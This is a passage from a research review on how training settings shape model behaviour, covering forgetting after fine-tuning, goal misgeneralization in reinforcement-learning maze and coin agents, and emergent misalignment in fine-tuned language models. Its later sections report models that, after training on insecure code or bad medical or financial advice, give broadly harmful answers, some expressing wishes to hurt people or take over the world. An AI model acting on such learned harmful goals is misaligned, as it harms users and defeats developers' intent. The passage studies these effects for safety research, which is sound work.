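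### Comparisons at equal loss

Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20 to 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens. They did more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. In some runs they used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the parameters a short way uphill at each step, calculates the gradient there, and applies it from the original position. This favours flat solutions but roughly doubles the computation per step.

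They pretrained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on computer code. At the same fine-tuning loss, pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model. But SAM might simply have acted like a shorter training run, since it also tends to leave a model with a similar or slightly higher pretraining loss. Springer and colleagues had found in 2025 that longer pretraining can make a model more prone to forgetting.

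Watts and colleagues therefore compared SAM and AdamW models at equal pretraining loss, and the SAM models still forgot less. This is the section's best evidence that a training choice can affect later adaptation even when the models fit the data equally well. However, matching the losses can mean comparing runs of different lengths, so the models may have been trained on different amounts of data.

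A larger test used OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Watts and colleagues trained it on another 50 billion tokens with either SAM or the standard recipe, and the two versions averaged 42.9 and 43.2 on benchmarks. When both were then fine-tuned to equal loss, the SAM version's benchmark scores fell 31 percent less than the standard version's after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22 percent less on another and 35 percent less on a general instruction dataset, but no less on a music dataset. Storing the weights at 4-bit precision, which reduces the memory a model needs, also did 40 percent less damage to the SAM version.

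Fine-tuning settings can also produce models that differ despite having the same loss. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each at several constant learning rates. At any given fine-tuning loss, the models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from those of the base model.

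Rofin and colleagues explain this by looking at single training steps. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the change in the representations but less than doubles the reduction in loss. Large steps therefore change the representations more for the same total reduction in loss. They matched the models' loss on the training examples, so the models may not have performed equally well on new examples of the fine-tuning task.

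One pair of runs by O'Neill and colleagues suggests that the learning-rate schedule matters too. They trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the data for one customer task. With a constant learning rate, the held-out loss was 0.13 and the IFEval score was 0.15. With a learning rate that fell during the run, the loss was 0.14 and the score was 0.39. Without repeat runs, we can't tell how much of this large difference in instruction-following was chance.

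### Settings that also change the pretraining loss

Most experiments on pretraining settings don't hold the loss fixed. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different values of weight decay (the usual default is 0.1) and then fine-tuned them. They tried ten or eleven values for most kinds of model, but only three for the largest and four for the one trained longest.

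| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with lowest pretraining loss | Weight decay with best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 design, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

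The last column gives the weight decay that produced the best average performance on six reasoning tasks. In every case but one, it is higher than the value that minimised pretraining loss. For the OLMo design trained on less data, the advantage of higher weight decay held at three pretraining learning rates and, on two datasets, for 27 combinations of fine-tuning settings.

The models trained on 140 tokens per parameter had pretraining losses of 2.609 with the default weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3, and 2.706 with 1.0. The two models with higher weight decay did better after fine-tuning, although the 1.0 model's benchmark accuracy beforehand was 56 percent, compared with 61 percent for the default. A better fit cannot explain their advantage, because they fitted the pretraining data worse. However, the 0.1 model came from an earlier project, so it may have differed in more than weight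 decay.

Han and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on general instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples, then scored how harmful their responses to 100 malicious prompts were. Higher weight decay again led to less harmful responses. This is the closest these pretraining studies come to testing a model's values, but it measures how well the model learns from safety training, not which goals it has afterwards.

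Choosing the peak learning rate involves a similar tradeoff between pretraining loss and later adaptation. In Watts and colleagues' 60-million-parameter models, raising the rate kept improving the learning-forgetting frontier even after it began to worsen pretraining loss. The highest rate they tried, 0.003, was ten times the rate with the lowest pretraining loss, and it also reduced the damage from 4-bit storage.

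They then varied how much of the run they spent lowering the learning rate. Lowering it over the last 20 percent of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but lowering it over the last 5 percent, the shortest period they tried, gave the best frontier.

Rofin and colleagues found a related pattern in checkpoints of larger models. They estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the parameters and measuring how much the predictions changed. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall, which is consistent with the stability limit. From that point, SmolLM3 checkpoints also forgot much more when fine-tuned. Rofin and colleagues describe the link between learning-rate decay and sharpness as correlational, and later checkpoints had also been trained on more data.

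A higher learning rate thus seems to make a model less prone to forgetting when used in pretraining, but more prone when used in fine-tuning.

### AdamW and Muon

Muon has become popular because it usually reaches a lower pretraining loss than AdamW for the same amount of computation. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, tested whether that advantage survives fine-tuning. They did nearly 600 pretraining runs, with models of 30 to 600 million parameters trained on up to 154 billion tokens, and about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on mathematics, music and general instructions.

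With each optimizer tuned for pretraining loss, Muon always reached the lowest loss. It also had the better learning-forgetting frontier when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW overtook it as the data increased. On one mathematics dataset, this happened at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and only 10 for the largest, or about 9.6 billion and 6 billion tokens in total. Developers usually train on far more than 10 tokens per parameter, so if the trend continued, AdamW would have the better frontier in most larger models.

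Li and colleagues link the earlier crossover in larger models to two changes. As models grow at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrinks and the extra forgetting in Muon models increases. AdamW also did better than Muon when they chose the pretraining settings for the best frontier instead of the lowest loss.

To explain the reversal, they took the score a model gives the right next token, subtracted the average score of the wrong tokens, and divided by the spread of the wrong scores. If the right token scores 12 and the wrong ones average 2 with a spread of 2, the ratio is 5. With a spread of 4, the ratio is 2.5, and a small disturbance is more likely to push some wrong token above the right one.

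For a simple memory that stores pairs of vectors, the ratio after one step of gradient descent, divided by the ratio after one step of Muon, provably rises with the number of facts and approaches about 1.18. The proof uses gradient descent instead of AdamW, but the language models followed the same pattern. Muon had the higher ratio with little data and AdamW with more, although the switch did not necessarily come at exactly the same point as in fine-tuning.

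These models were trained on equal amounts of data but reached different losses. Muon's lower loss can't directly explain why its models did worse after fine-tuning, but it may do so indirectly if a Muon model resembles an AdamW model that has trained for longer and become more fragile. Watts and colleagues addressed this possibility for SAM by comparing models at equal loss, but Li and colleagues didn't address it for Muon in their main comparison.

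### The cost of switching optimizers

Most open models are pretrained with AdamW, and Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that switching to Muon for fine-tuning does harm. They pretrained two models with 561 million parameters, one with AdamW and one with Muon, and tuned them to have similar benchmark scores. They then fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text with each optimizer, trying several learning rates and averaging the results over three seeds.

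| Pretraining optimizer | Fine-tuned with Adam | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.710 | 0.719 |
| Muon | 0.739 | 0.716 |

The numbers are perplexities (e raised to the power of the loss) divided by the base model's perplexity, so lower is better. Both models did better when fine-tuned with the same optimizer used in pretraining, by the equivalent of about 0.01 in loss for the Adam model and 0.03 for the Muon model. LoRA, which limits how far fine-tuning can change a model, reduced both gaps.

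Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, reached the opposite conclusion about final performance. They pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 24 billion tokens, using seven mixtures of AdamW and Muon updates. They then fine-tuned each model with each of the seven mixtures, running three seeds for each of the 49 combinations.

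If Muon is the better optimizer, a model that uses it in both stages will do well even if matching the optimizers has no benefit. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the average effect of each stage's optimizer, and found that matched pairs did no better than the two effects together would predict. The pure AdamW pair scored 0.2 points below the prediction and the pure Muon pair 0.2 points above, which is comparable to the variation between seeds. Matching did reduce forgetting of pretraining text, but this did not improve the benchmark scores.

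Their results with eight times as much pretraining data are less clear. Fine-tuning with Muon instead of AdamW raised the average score of the Muon-pretrained model from 24.7 to 27.6, but barely changed that of the AdamW-pretrained model, which scored 21.9 with Muon and 22.0 with AdamW. The same calculation on these four averages gives matched pairs an advantage of 0.75 points, compared with 0.1 for the corresponding four at the smaller scale. So the benefit of matching may grow with the amount of pretraining data.

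The two studies also disagree about Llama 2-7B, an open model that its developers pretrained with AdamW. On a test of school mathematics, Qu and colleagues got 61.7 percent after full fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4 percent with Muon, while Zhao and colleagues got 50.4 percent with AdamW and 52.3 percent with Muon. Qu and colleagues trained on mathematics alone and tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained on a broad mixture of tasks and used one learning rate for both. The learning rate can greatly affect such comparisons. When Zhao and colleagues continued pretraining their own models at a single rate, matched optimizers had an advantage, but it disappeared once they tuned the rate for each combination.

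Zhao and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' crossover. Their larger pretraining runs used about 160 tokens per parameter, far beyond the point where AdamW should have overtaken Muon, yet the Muon-pretrained models scored 2.7 to 5.7 points higher after fine-tuning. This might be partly because the Muon models' pretraining loss was 0.064 lower, and because benchmark averages don't capture forgetting as a learning-forgetting frontier does. The fine-tuning data may also have caused less forgetting. Zhao and colleagues used the Tülu 3 instruction mixture, and in Watts and colleagues' small models flatter pretraining helped least on that dataset, probably because it resembles ordinary pretraining text.

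## Reinforcement-learning agents and the goals they acquire

Goals are easier to measure in a maze or a simple video game than in a language model, because researchers can move the reward and watch where the agent goes.

In reinforcement learning, the network computes a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training raises the average return (the total reward from an episode) instead of lowering a loss on fixed examples, so two agents fit their training equally well if their average returns are equal. Two settings are specific to this kind of training. The discount factor γ makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The entropy bonus rewards the agent for acting somewhat randomly, so that it keeps exploring.

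### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the coin experiment described in the first section. The agent starts at the left of an obstacle course and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it.

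Running to the end and running to the coin earn the same reward in every training level, so the two goals fit the training data equally well. When just 2 percent of the training levels instead had a randomly placed coin, agents pursued the coin far more reliably in the test.

"The end of the level" is only a rough description of what the agent learned. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's predictions were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot where the critic predicted the most reward. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin in the same training run.

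In another experiment, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, following colour instead of shape.

All the agents in these games had the same learning rate (0.0005), discount factor (0.999) and entropy bonus (0.01). Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across seeds. The experiments show that a correct reward does not guarantee that an agent will learn the intended goal, but they do not show whether a different learning rate would have produced an agent that seeks the coin.

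### Which colour channel the agent uses

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the test of colour against shape had a problem, because shrinking the image to the agent's resolution made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a smaller maze with clearer objects, which cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in seed, which set the initial weights and the training levels.

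Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line while others preferred the gem, and most remained competent. Images store red, green and blue in separate channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and earn the same reward.

An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see a red line against a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents a red line and a green line on black, the agents split roughly evenly between the two. An agent's preference between these lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore an arbitrary choice of channel.

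Some outcomes were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who trained ten copies would probably not see such a case.

In the first of these experiments, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained the agents for 10 million steps to make sure they all converged. A converged agent should collect nearly all the available reward whichever channel it uses, so the study is close to a matched comparison of goals, although it did not match the agents' returns within a stated tolerance. Like the earlier experiments with seeds, it also did not vary a setting.

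### Goals learned one after another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent's training history predicts its preferences. Their agents searched random 8 × 8 mazes for an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 possible objects, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, giving 108 agents in total. They trained another 190 agents on one or two goals, with an irrelevant object also present in some mazes.

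Brown and Young measured preferences by placing two objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each pair. They added a fourth colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs.

Training rewarded the agents for finding one particular object, so it did not determine how they would choose between two unfamiliar ones. Their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, so that

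P(A chosen over B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ is the function used earlier for reward models. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7 percent of the held-out pairs.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, though this depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects. Black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest feature.

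Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier training could prevent the agent from learning a new preference. After training on a red diamond, further training on a red cross strengthened the preference for red but produced a much weaker preference for crosses than training on a red cross alone, probably because the agent could already find the new goal by its colour.

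Brown and Young then built a simple model to predict these preferences. It represents each agent by ten numbers, which change during a simulated version of its training. If they start at zero and training converges, the predicted value of an object o after training on a goal g, as a fraction of the goal's own value, is

(φₒ · M · φ_g) / (φ_g · M · φ_g),

where φ lists an object's features and M is a fitted table of similarities between features. For an agent trained on a red cross, their table gives 0.63 for a blue cross and 0.29 for a red diamond, so the model predicts that the agent will prefer the object with the same shape.

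The model's average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. The error rose to 0.204 when the model ignored all but the last stage of training, but only to 0.153 when it ignored the order of the stages. The goals an agent had trained on therefore mattered much more than their order, although order had a clear effect when two goals shared a feature.

Brown and Young call the fitted numbers behind this table "hyperparameters", but they belong to the model that predicts the agents' behaviour, not to the agents' training. Every agent had the same learning rate (0.0001), discount factor (0.95) and entropy bonus (0.01), and a single seed. The experiment varied the data and their order, and it did not compare agents with equal returns on the same task.

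The preference for shape contrasts with the 89 percent preference for colour in Langosco and colleagues' maze. The two experiments differ in network architecture, image resolution, objects, learning rate and discount factor, so comparing them cannot show whether a training setting contributed to the reversal.

### When a simpler policy wins

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a mathematical reason why training might favour a simple policy that pursues the wrong goal. They extend singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter values produce the same behaviour. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every set of parameters and updates these probabilities as data arrive.

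The theory uses two properties of a policy. Its regret, G, is the gap between its average return and the best possible one. Its complexity, λ, which they call the local learning coefficient, measures how precisely the parameters must be set. When λ is low, a relatively large volume of nearby parameter values does almost as well. After n episodes, the free energy of the region around a policy is approximately

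F = nG + λ log n,

and the learner concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy. Regret is multiplied by n and complexity only by log n, so complexity can dominate at first but regret wins in the end.

Suppose that one policy heads for the corner of a maze, where there is usually cheese, and another goes to the cheese wherever it is. The corner policy has a regret of 0.05 and a complexity of 126, and the cheese policy has a regret of 0 and a complexity of 329. (The complexities are estimates from an experiment by Elliott and colleagues, but the regrets are invented.)

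| Episodes | Free energy of corner policy | Free energy of cheese policy | Favoured policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,661 | 3,030 | Corner |
| 100,000 | 6,451 | 3,788 | Cheese |

The switch comes when n / log n equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret, which is 203 / 0.05 = 4,060, so n is about 43,000. The change is abrupt because the probabilities depend exponentially on free energy.

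If the cheese were always in the corner, both policies would have zero regret, and the simpler one would be preferred for any large n. Collecting more of the same data would only strengthen that preference.

The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* makes a similar argument informally, suggesting that going to the end of a level takes fewer parameters to specify than collecting a coin and then going to the end. By the same reasoning as the volume hypothesis, training would then be more likely to find the simpler goal. The post proposes ways to test this, but they were not carried out for lack of time.

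Elliott and colleagues tested their theory with a simulated mouse in an open 11 × 11 grid. In one set of 25 runs, the cheese was always in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agents typically went through three stages:

- They moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. The average estimated complexity was 28.
- They headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Complexity rose to 126.
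- They went directly to the cheese, and complexity reached 329.

At each transition, regret fell sharply while complexity rose, as the theory predicts. Elliott and colleagues note that if one run had stopped after 2,000 steps, the agent would not yet have been seeking the cheese in general. They argue that goal misgeneralization may be a case of training selecting a simple policy over a better but more complex one.

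The proof concerns an idealised Bayesian learner, and exactly how it relates to gradient-based training is an open question. The policies in the three stages also have different regrets, so the experiment is evidence of a tradeoff between performance and simplicity, not of a choice between equally good fits.

### Changing the objective

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, replaced the usual training objective, maximising average return, with minimax regret. Suppose the best possible return is 1 in every level, the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of levels, and a corner-seeking agent earns nothing in those levels and 1 in the rest. Its average return is 0.01 below the maximum, so a training run that gets within 0.01 of the maximum could produce either a cheese-seeking or a corner-seeking agent.

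Minimax regret trains the agent to minimize its worst-case regret. The corner-seeking agent does as badly as possible by this measure because it has a regret of 1 in the levels where it ignores the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within some tolerance of the lowest achievable, its average return on any mixture of the available levels is within the same tolerance of the best. Their main proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level.

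In practice, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them more often. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced agents that sought the corner unless about 10 percent or more of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. With the regret-based methods, 1 percent was enough for agents to learn to seek the cheese.

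Changing the objective therefore changed which goal the agents acquired. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not compare agents with equal returns, but at 1 percent, an agent that ignores misplaced cheese loses so little return that a developer could overlook it.

The results depend on how accurately the adversary estimates regret, which requires knowing how well the best agent would do. In a harder task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were biased. A version that calculated the best possible return exactly prevented the problem in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. This calculation is rarely possible outside simple games.

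Much of the benefit comes from changing the data, since the adversary shows the agent more levels in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. Minimax regret can thus magnify a small difference between the goals. If they lead to the same behaviour in every original level, the adversary has to be able to create levels where they don't, and the reward in those levels has to be correct.

### More than breaking ties

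One interpretation of these results is that reward determines which policies are best, and the training procedure's biases only determine which of these the agent learns. Research on the internals of a maze-solving network led to an objection to this view.

The network had trained in mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, so going to the corner was not enough to earn the reward. When researchers placed the cheese elsewhere, the agent did not reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. According to the objection, if reward always took priority, training should have produced an agent that always went to the cheese.

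In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found channels in the network that track the location of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze that had cheese in the bottom right. The agent still usually headed for the top right, where the cheese had been in training. The network seems to have learned several tendencies whose strength depends on the situation, and a tendency to go to the corner would not maximise reward by itself.

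This is good evidence against assuming that an agent has a single, simple goal, but weaker evidence that the agent earned less reward than it could have during training. An agent that goes towards the top right and then to any cheese nearby would find the cheese in the training mazes, so this combination of tendencies could still be one of the best policies.

Other experiments support the objection more directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner-seeking agents missed reward in several percent of their training levels, and Elliott and colleagues' agents followed clearly suboptimal policies for long periods. The strict version of the tie-breaking view also implies that training should produce a network that memorised its levels rather than any policy that did even slightly worse on them, and few researchers would predict that.

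Training settings may therefore matter even when two goals earn different rewards. They can affect how long an agent follows a simpler policy and whether it abandons that policy before the developer stops training.

### Experiments that vary the settings

The study by Elliott and colleagues offers some direct evidence of this, because they trained agents with three different discount factors (0.97, 0.98 and 0.99). They combined each with four values of α, the share of episodes in which the cheese could be anywhere, and used 14 or 15 seeds for each of the 12 combinations.

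Higher discount factors delayed the corner-seeking stage. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of steps before it began:

steps = −180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ).

With α = 0.5, this gives about 670 steps for γ = 0.97 and 1,670 for γ = 0.99. If a developer stopped training at 1,000 steps, the agent with γ = 0.97 would be heading for the corner, while the agent with γ = 0.99 would still be moving up or left at random. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, agents went from random movement to seeking the cheese without a corner-seeking stage.

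The discount factor can therefore affect which goal an agent has when training stops early. This does not show that the discount factor changes the final goal, since going directly to the cheese is the best policy for every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Agents trained with different discount factors are also not a matched comparison, because their returns are calculated differently.

Other related studies do not establish whether hyperparameters affect which goal an agent learns. *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization* (2019) examined settings such as the discount factor and regularisation, and found that many of their effects on generalisation depend on one another. However, it measured performance, and an agent can score low because it is incompetent or because it pursues the wrong goal. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback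 to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) tested a possible remedy in a maze, but used the same learning rate, discount factor and entropy bonus as Langosco and colleagues to allow a direct comparison.

The entropy bonus would be particularly hard to study because an agent's actions determine which situations it learns from. In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) proved that, in a standard problem where a controller steers a simple system, how well the controller handles new starting states depends on how much exploration the system induces from the starting states used in training. An entropy bonus also affects exploration, so it could change an agent's goal both by changing the data and by favouring one of several policies that fit the same data.

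Apart from the work on the discount factor, there is very little evidence. No published experiment seems to have varied the learning rate, entropy bonus or strength of weight decay and measured which goal the agents acquire.

Such an experiment need not take much compute. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze, training 100 agents at each of two learning rates would take about 133 GPU hours. If about half the agents at one learning rate preferred the green line to the yellow gem, a share more than about 14 percentage points higher or lower at the other rate would be unlikely to arise by chance. Researchers would also have to check that the two groups earned equal returns in training.

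## Fine-tuned language models that turn broadly or narrowly harmful

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programming answers with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers expressed a wish to hurt people or take over the world.

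This allows a test like the ones with mazes. A model that writes insecure code may have learned a narrow habit or a general tendency to do harm, since either would produce the training examples. Asking it about other subjects shows which it learned. This is probably the closest that experiments on language models have come to testing whether training settings select values. But the evidence consists of answers to questions, and a model that gives harmful answers does not necessarily pursue a harmful goal over time.

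Most studies use eight open-ended questions from the original work, such as what the model would wish for or how to make money quickly. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing the results. The misalignment rate was 20 percent on those questions but 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

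### A narrow solution and a broad one

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model that gives bad medical advice but is otherwise harmless. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. After ordinary training, the model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones.

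Adding good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that was harmful only in medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice. With enough good advice to remove the broad misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

A KL penalty worked better. Soligo and colleagues wrote parallel examples of good and bad advice in other domains, such as finance, and applied the penalty to these, with the original chat model as the reference. Training then minimised

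(loss on bad medical advice) + λ · (KL divergence on other advice),

where λ is the weight of the penalty. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

A smaller λ could produce a model that only looked narrowly harmful. It gave no misaligned answers at first, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to it. The general tendency was present but too weak to show in the answers. With a larger λ, the same scaling did not make the model broadly misaligned. Both models would have scored perfectly on an ordinary evaluation.

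Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and broad solutions in three forms: a single vector added to the model's internal activity, a LoRA adapter of rank 1 and one of rank 32. All three acted on one of the model's 48 layers. They made three comparisons:

- *Efficiency.* They multiplied the learned parameters by a range of factors and measured the training loss each time. The broad solution usually reached its lowest loss at a smaller norm, and that loss was lower than the narrow solution's best.
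- *Stability.* They replaced the learned parameters x with √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is random noise at right angles to x. At every noise level ε, the loss of the narrow solution rose more.
- *Further training.* They started from the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the medical data. The model became broadly misaligned again.

The KL penalty therefore determined whether the model became narrowly or broadly harmful, but the two solutions did not fit the training data equally well. The broad solution had lower loss on the medical examples, so ordinary training would tend to favor it. The penalty also added information, because it was calculated on examples from other domains, where the two solutions behave differently. Moving the coin in some of the training levels adds information in a similar way.

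Weight decay should not favour the narrow solution either. The broad solution has both lower loss and smaller parameters, so its loss plus penalty is lower at any strength of decay. The stability result also suggests that a high learning rate might favour the broad solution, if the narrow one is sharper in the directions that matter for training. Soligo and colleagues did not test either setting in these comparisons.

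### Why the broad solution might fit better

Surprisingly, a model can get better at giving bad medical advice by becoming harmful in general. One proposed explanation is that the narrow solution needs a condition, "give harmful advice only if the question is medical", which the model applies imperfectly.

The loss punishes rare failures heavily. Suppose that the broad model always gives the harmful next word a probability of 0.80, for a loss of 0.22. The narrow model gives it 0.85 on 95 percent of examples, but on the other 5 percent it fails to recognise a medical question and gives the harmful word only 0.01. Its average loss is

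0.95 × 0.16 + 0.05 × 4.61 = 0.38.

The narrow model is better on most examples and still has the higher loss. (These numbers are invented.)

Language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and a model could treat unclear questions as medical without giving harmful answers to unrelated ones, such as questions about dinner parties. Restricting harmful answers to medical questions can still raise the loss, even if the restriction never fails outright. A question about jaw pain, for example, might be medical or dental. A model that puts the probability that it is medical at 95 percent would have to lower the probability of the harmful word from 0.80 to about 0.76, which raises the loss from 0.22 to 0.27. A model without the restriction would keep the probability at 0.80.

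If this explanation is right, narrow models should be less confident in their bad advice when a question looks less medical. Until someone tests this, the explanation is only plausible. Some of the difference in loss may also come from the extra penalty used to train the narrow model, since extra penalties usually make the fit worse. But the penalty alone cannot explain why the model moved away from the narrow solution after the penalty was removed.

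The explanation also leaves open why a language model has such an efficient way to be harmful in general. Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already made this distinction important. If so, fine-tuning settings have to work against a preference that existed before fine-tuning.

### Twenty-nine learning-rate schedules

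Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a less harmful solution without adding a penalty. They reasoned that different learning-rate schedules might lead training to different minima of the loss, some of which might cause less broad misalignment.

Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice. They tried 29 learning-rate schedules of two general kinds. Cosine schedules warmed up for 5, 30 or 80 steps of a run of about 300, then lowered the rate smoothly, in some cases with restarts. Cyclic schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the rate.

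In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models with a lower loss on the harmful examples were also more misaligned elsewhere. A schedule under which the model learned less would therefore look safer. To rule this out, they looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score. Their measure, the Max Score Difference, is the largest gap in alignment score among these pairs.

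Suppose run A has a loss of 1.50 and an alignment score of 40, and run B has a loss of 1.52 and a score of 30. Run A fits the harmful data better but is less misaligned, so this pair counts, with a difference of 10. If run A had scored 25, the pair would follow the usual pattern and not count.

| Questions | Number of questions | Max Score Difference | Correlation between loss and alignment score |
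|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, in three formats | 24 | 16.1 | 0.83 |
| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 | 0.42 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| Harmfulness questions | 24 | 14.4 | 0.44 |
| Harmfulness questions | 320 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

Some schedules looked much better than others with 24 questions, but with 320 the largest exception was 1.5 points out of 100, as we would expect if the exceptions were mostly noise. Twenty-nine runs form 406 pairs, and the largest of so many differences will be well above zero even if all the schedules are equally good. Someone using only the original 24 questions could easily have reported a 16-point benefit from choosing the right schedule.

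All the schedules seem to have produced broadly misaligned models, since the average alignment score was 18 on the harmfulness questions and 34 on the general ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs may have reached the same minimum of the loss or different minima that all cause emergent misalignment.

This is good evidence that these schedules make little difference, and it is closer to a matched comparison than most work on emergent misalignment. But the range of settings was narrow. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate had very similar training curves, and the cosine curves converged by the end. The learning rates in the example runs, 0.00001 and 0.00003, differed only by a factor of three. The experiment also covers only one model, one dataset and one fine-tuning method.

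The measure also misses some interesting pairs, because it counts a pair only if the better-aligned run has the lower loss. A pair would be just as interesting if one run had a far better alignment score and a loss only 0.001 higher. Comparing all pairs whose losses are within a small tolerance would include such cases.

Zhang and colleagues' result is easy to reconcile with that of Soligo and colleagues. If the broad solution fits better and has smaller parameters, most ordinary schedules should reach it. Keeping a model away from it took a strong penalty calculated on other data.

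### Smaller steps and earlier stopping

Schreiber and Goldstein tested the effect of the learning rate more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at the default learning rate and at 0.03 times the default, and compared each model with one trained on secure code. At the default rate, the model trained on insecure code scored 2.38 points lower for alignment on a ten-point scale. At the lower rate, the gap shrank by 76.5 percent to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7 percent of its performance at writing insecure code.

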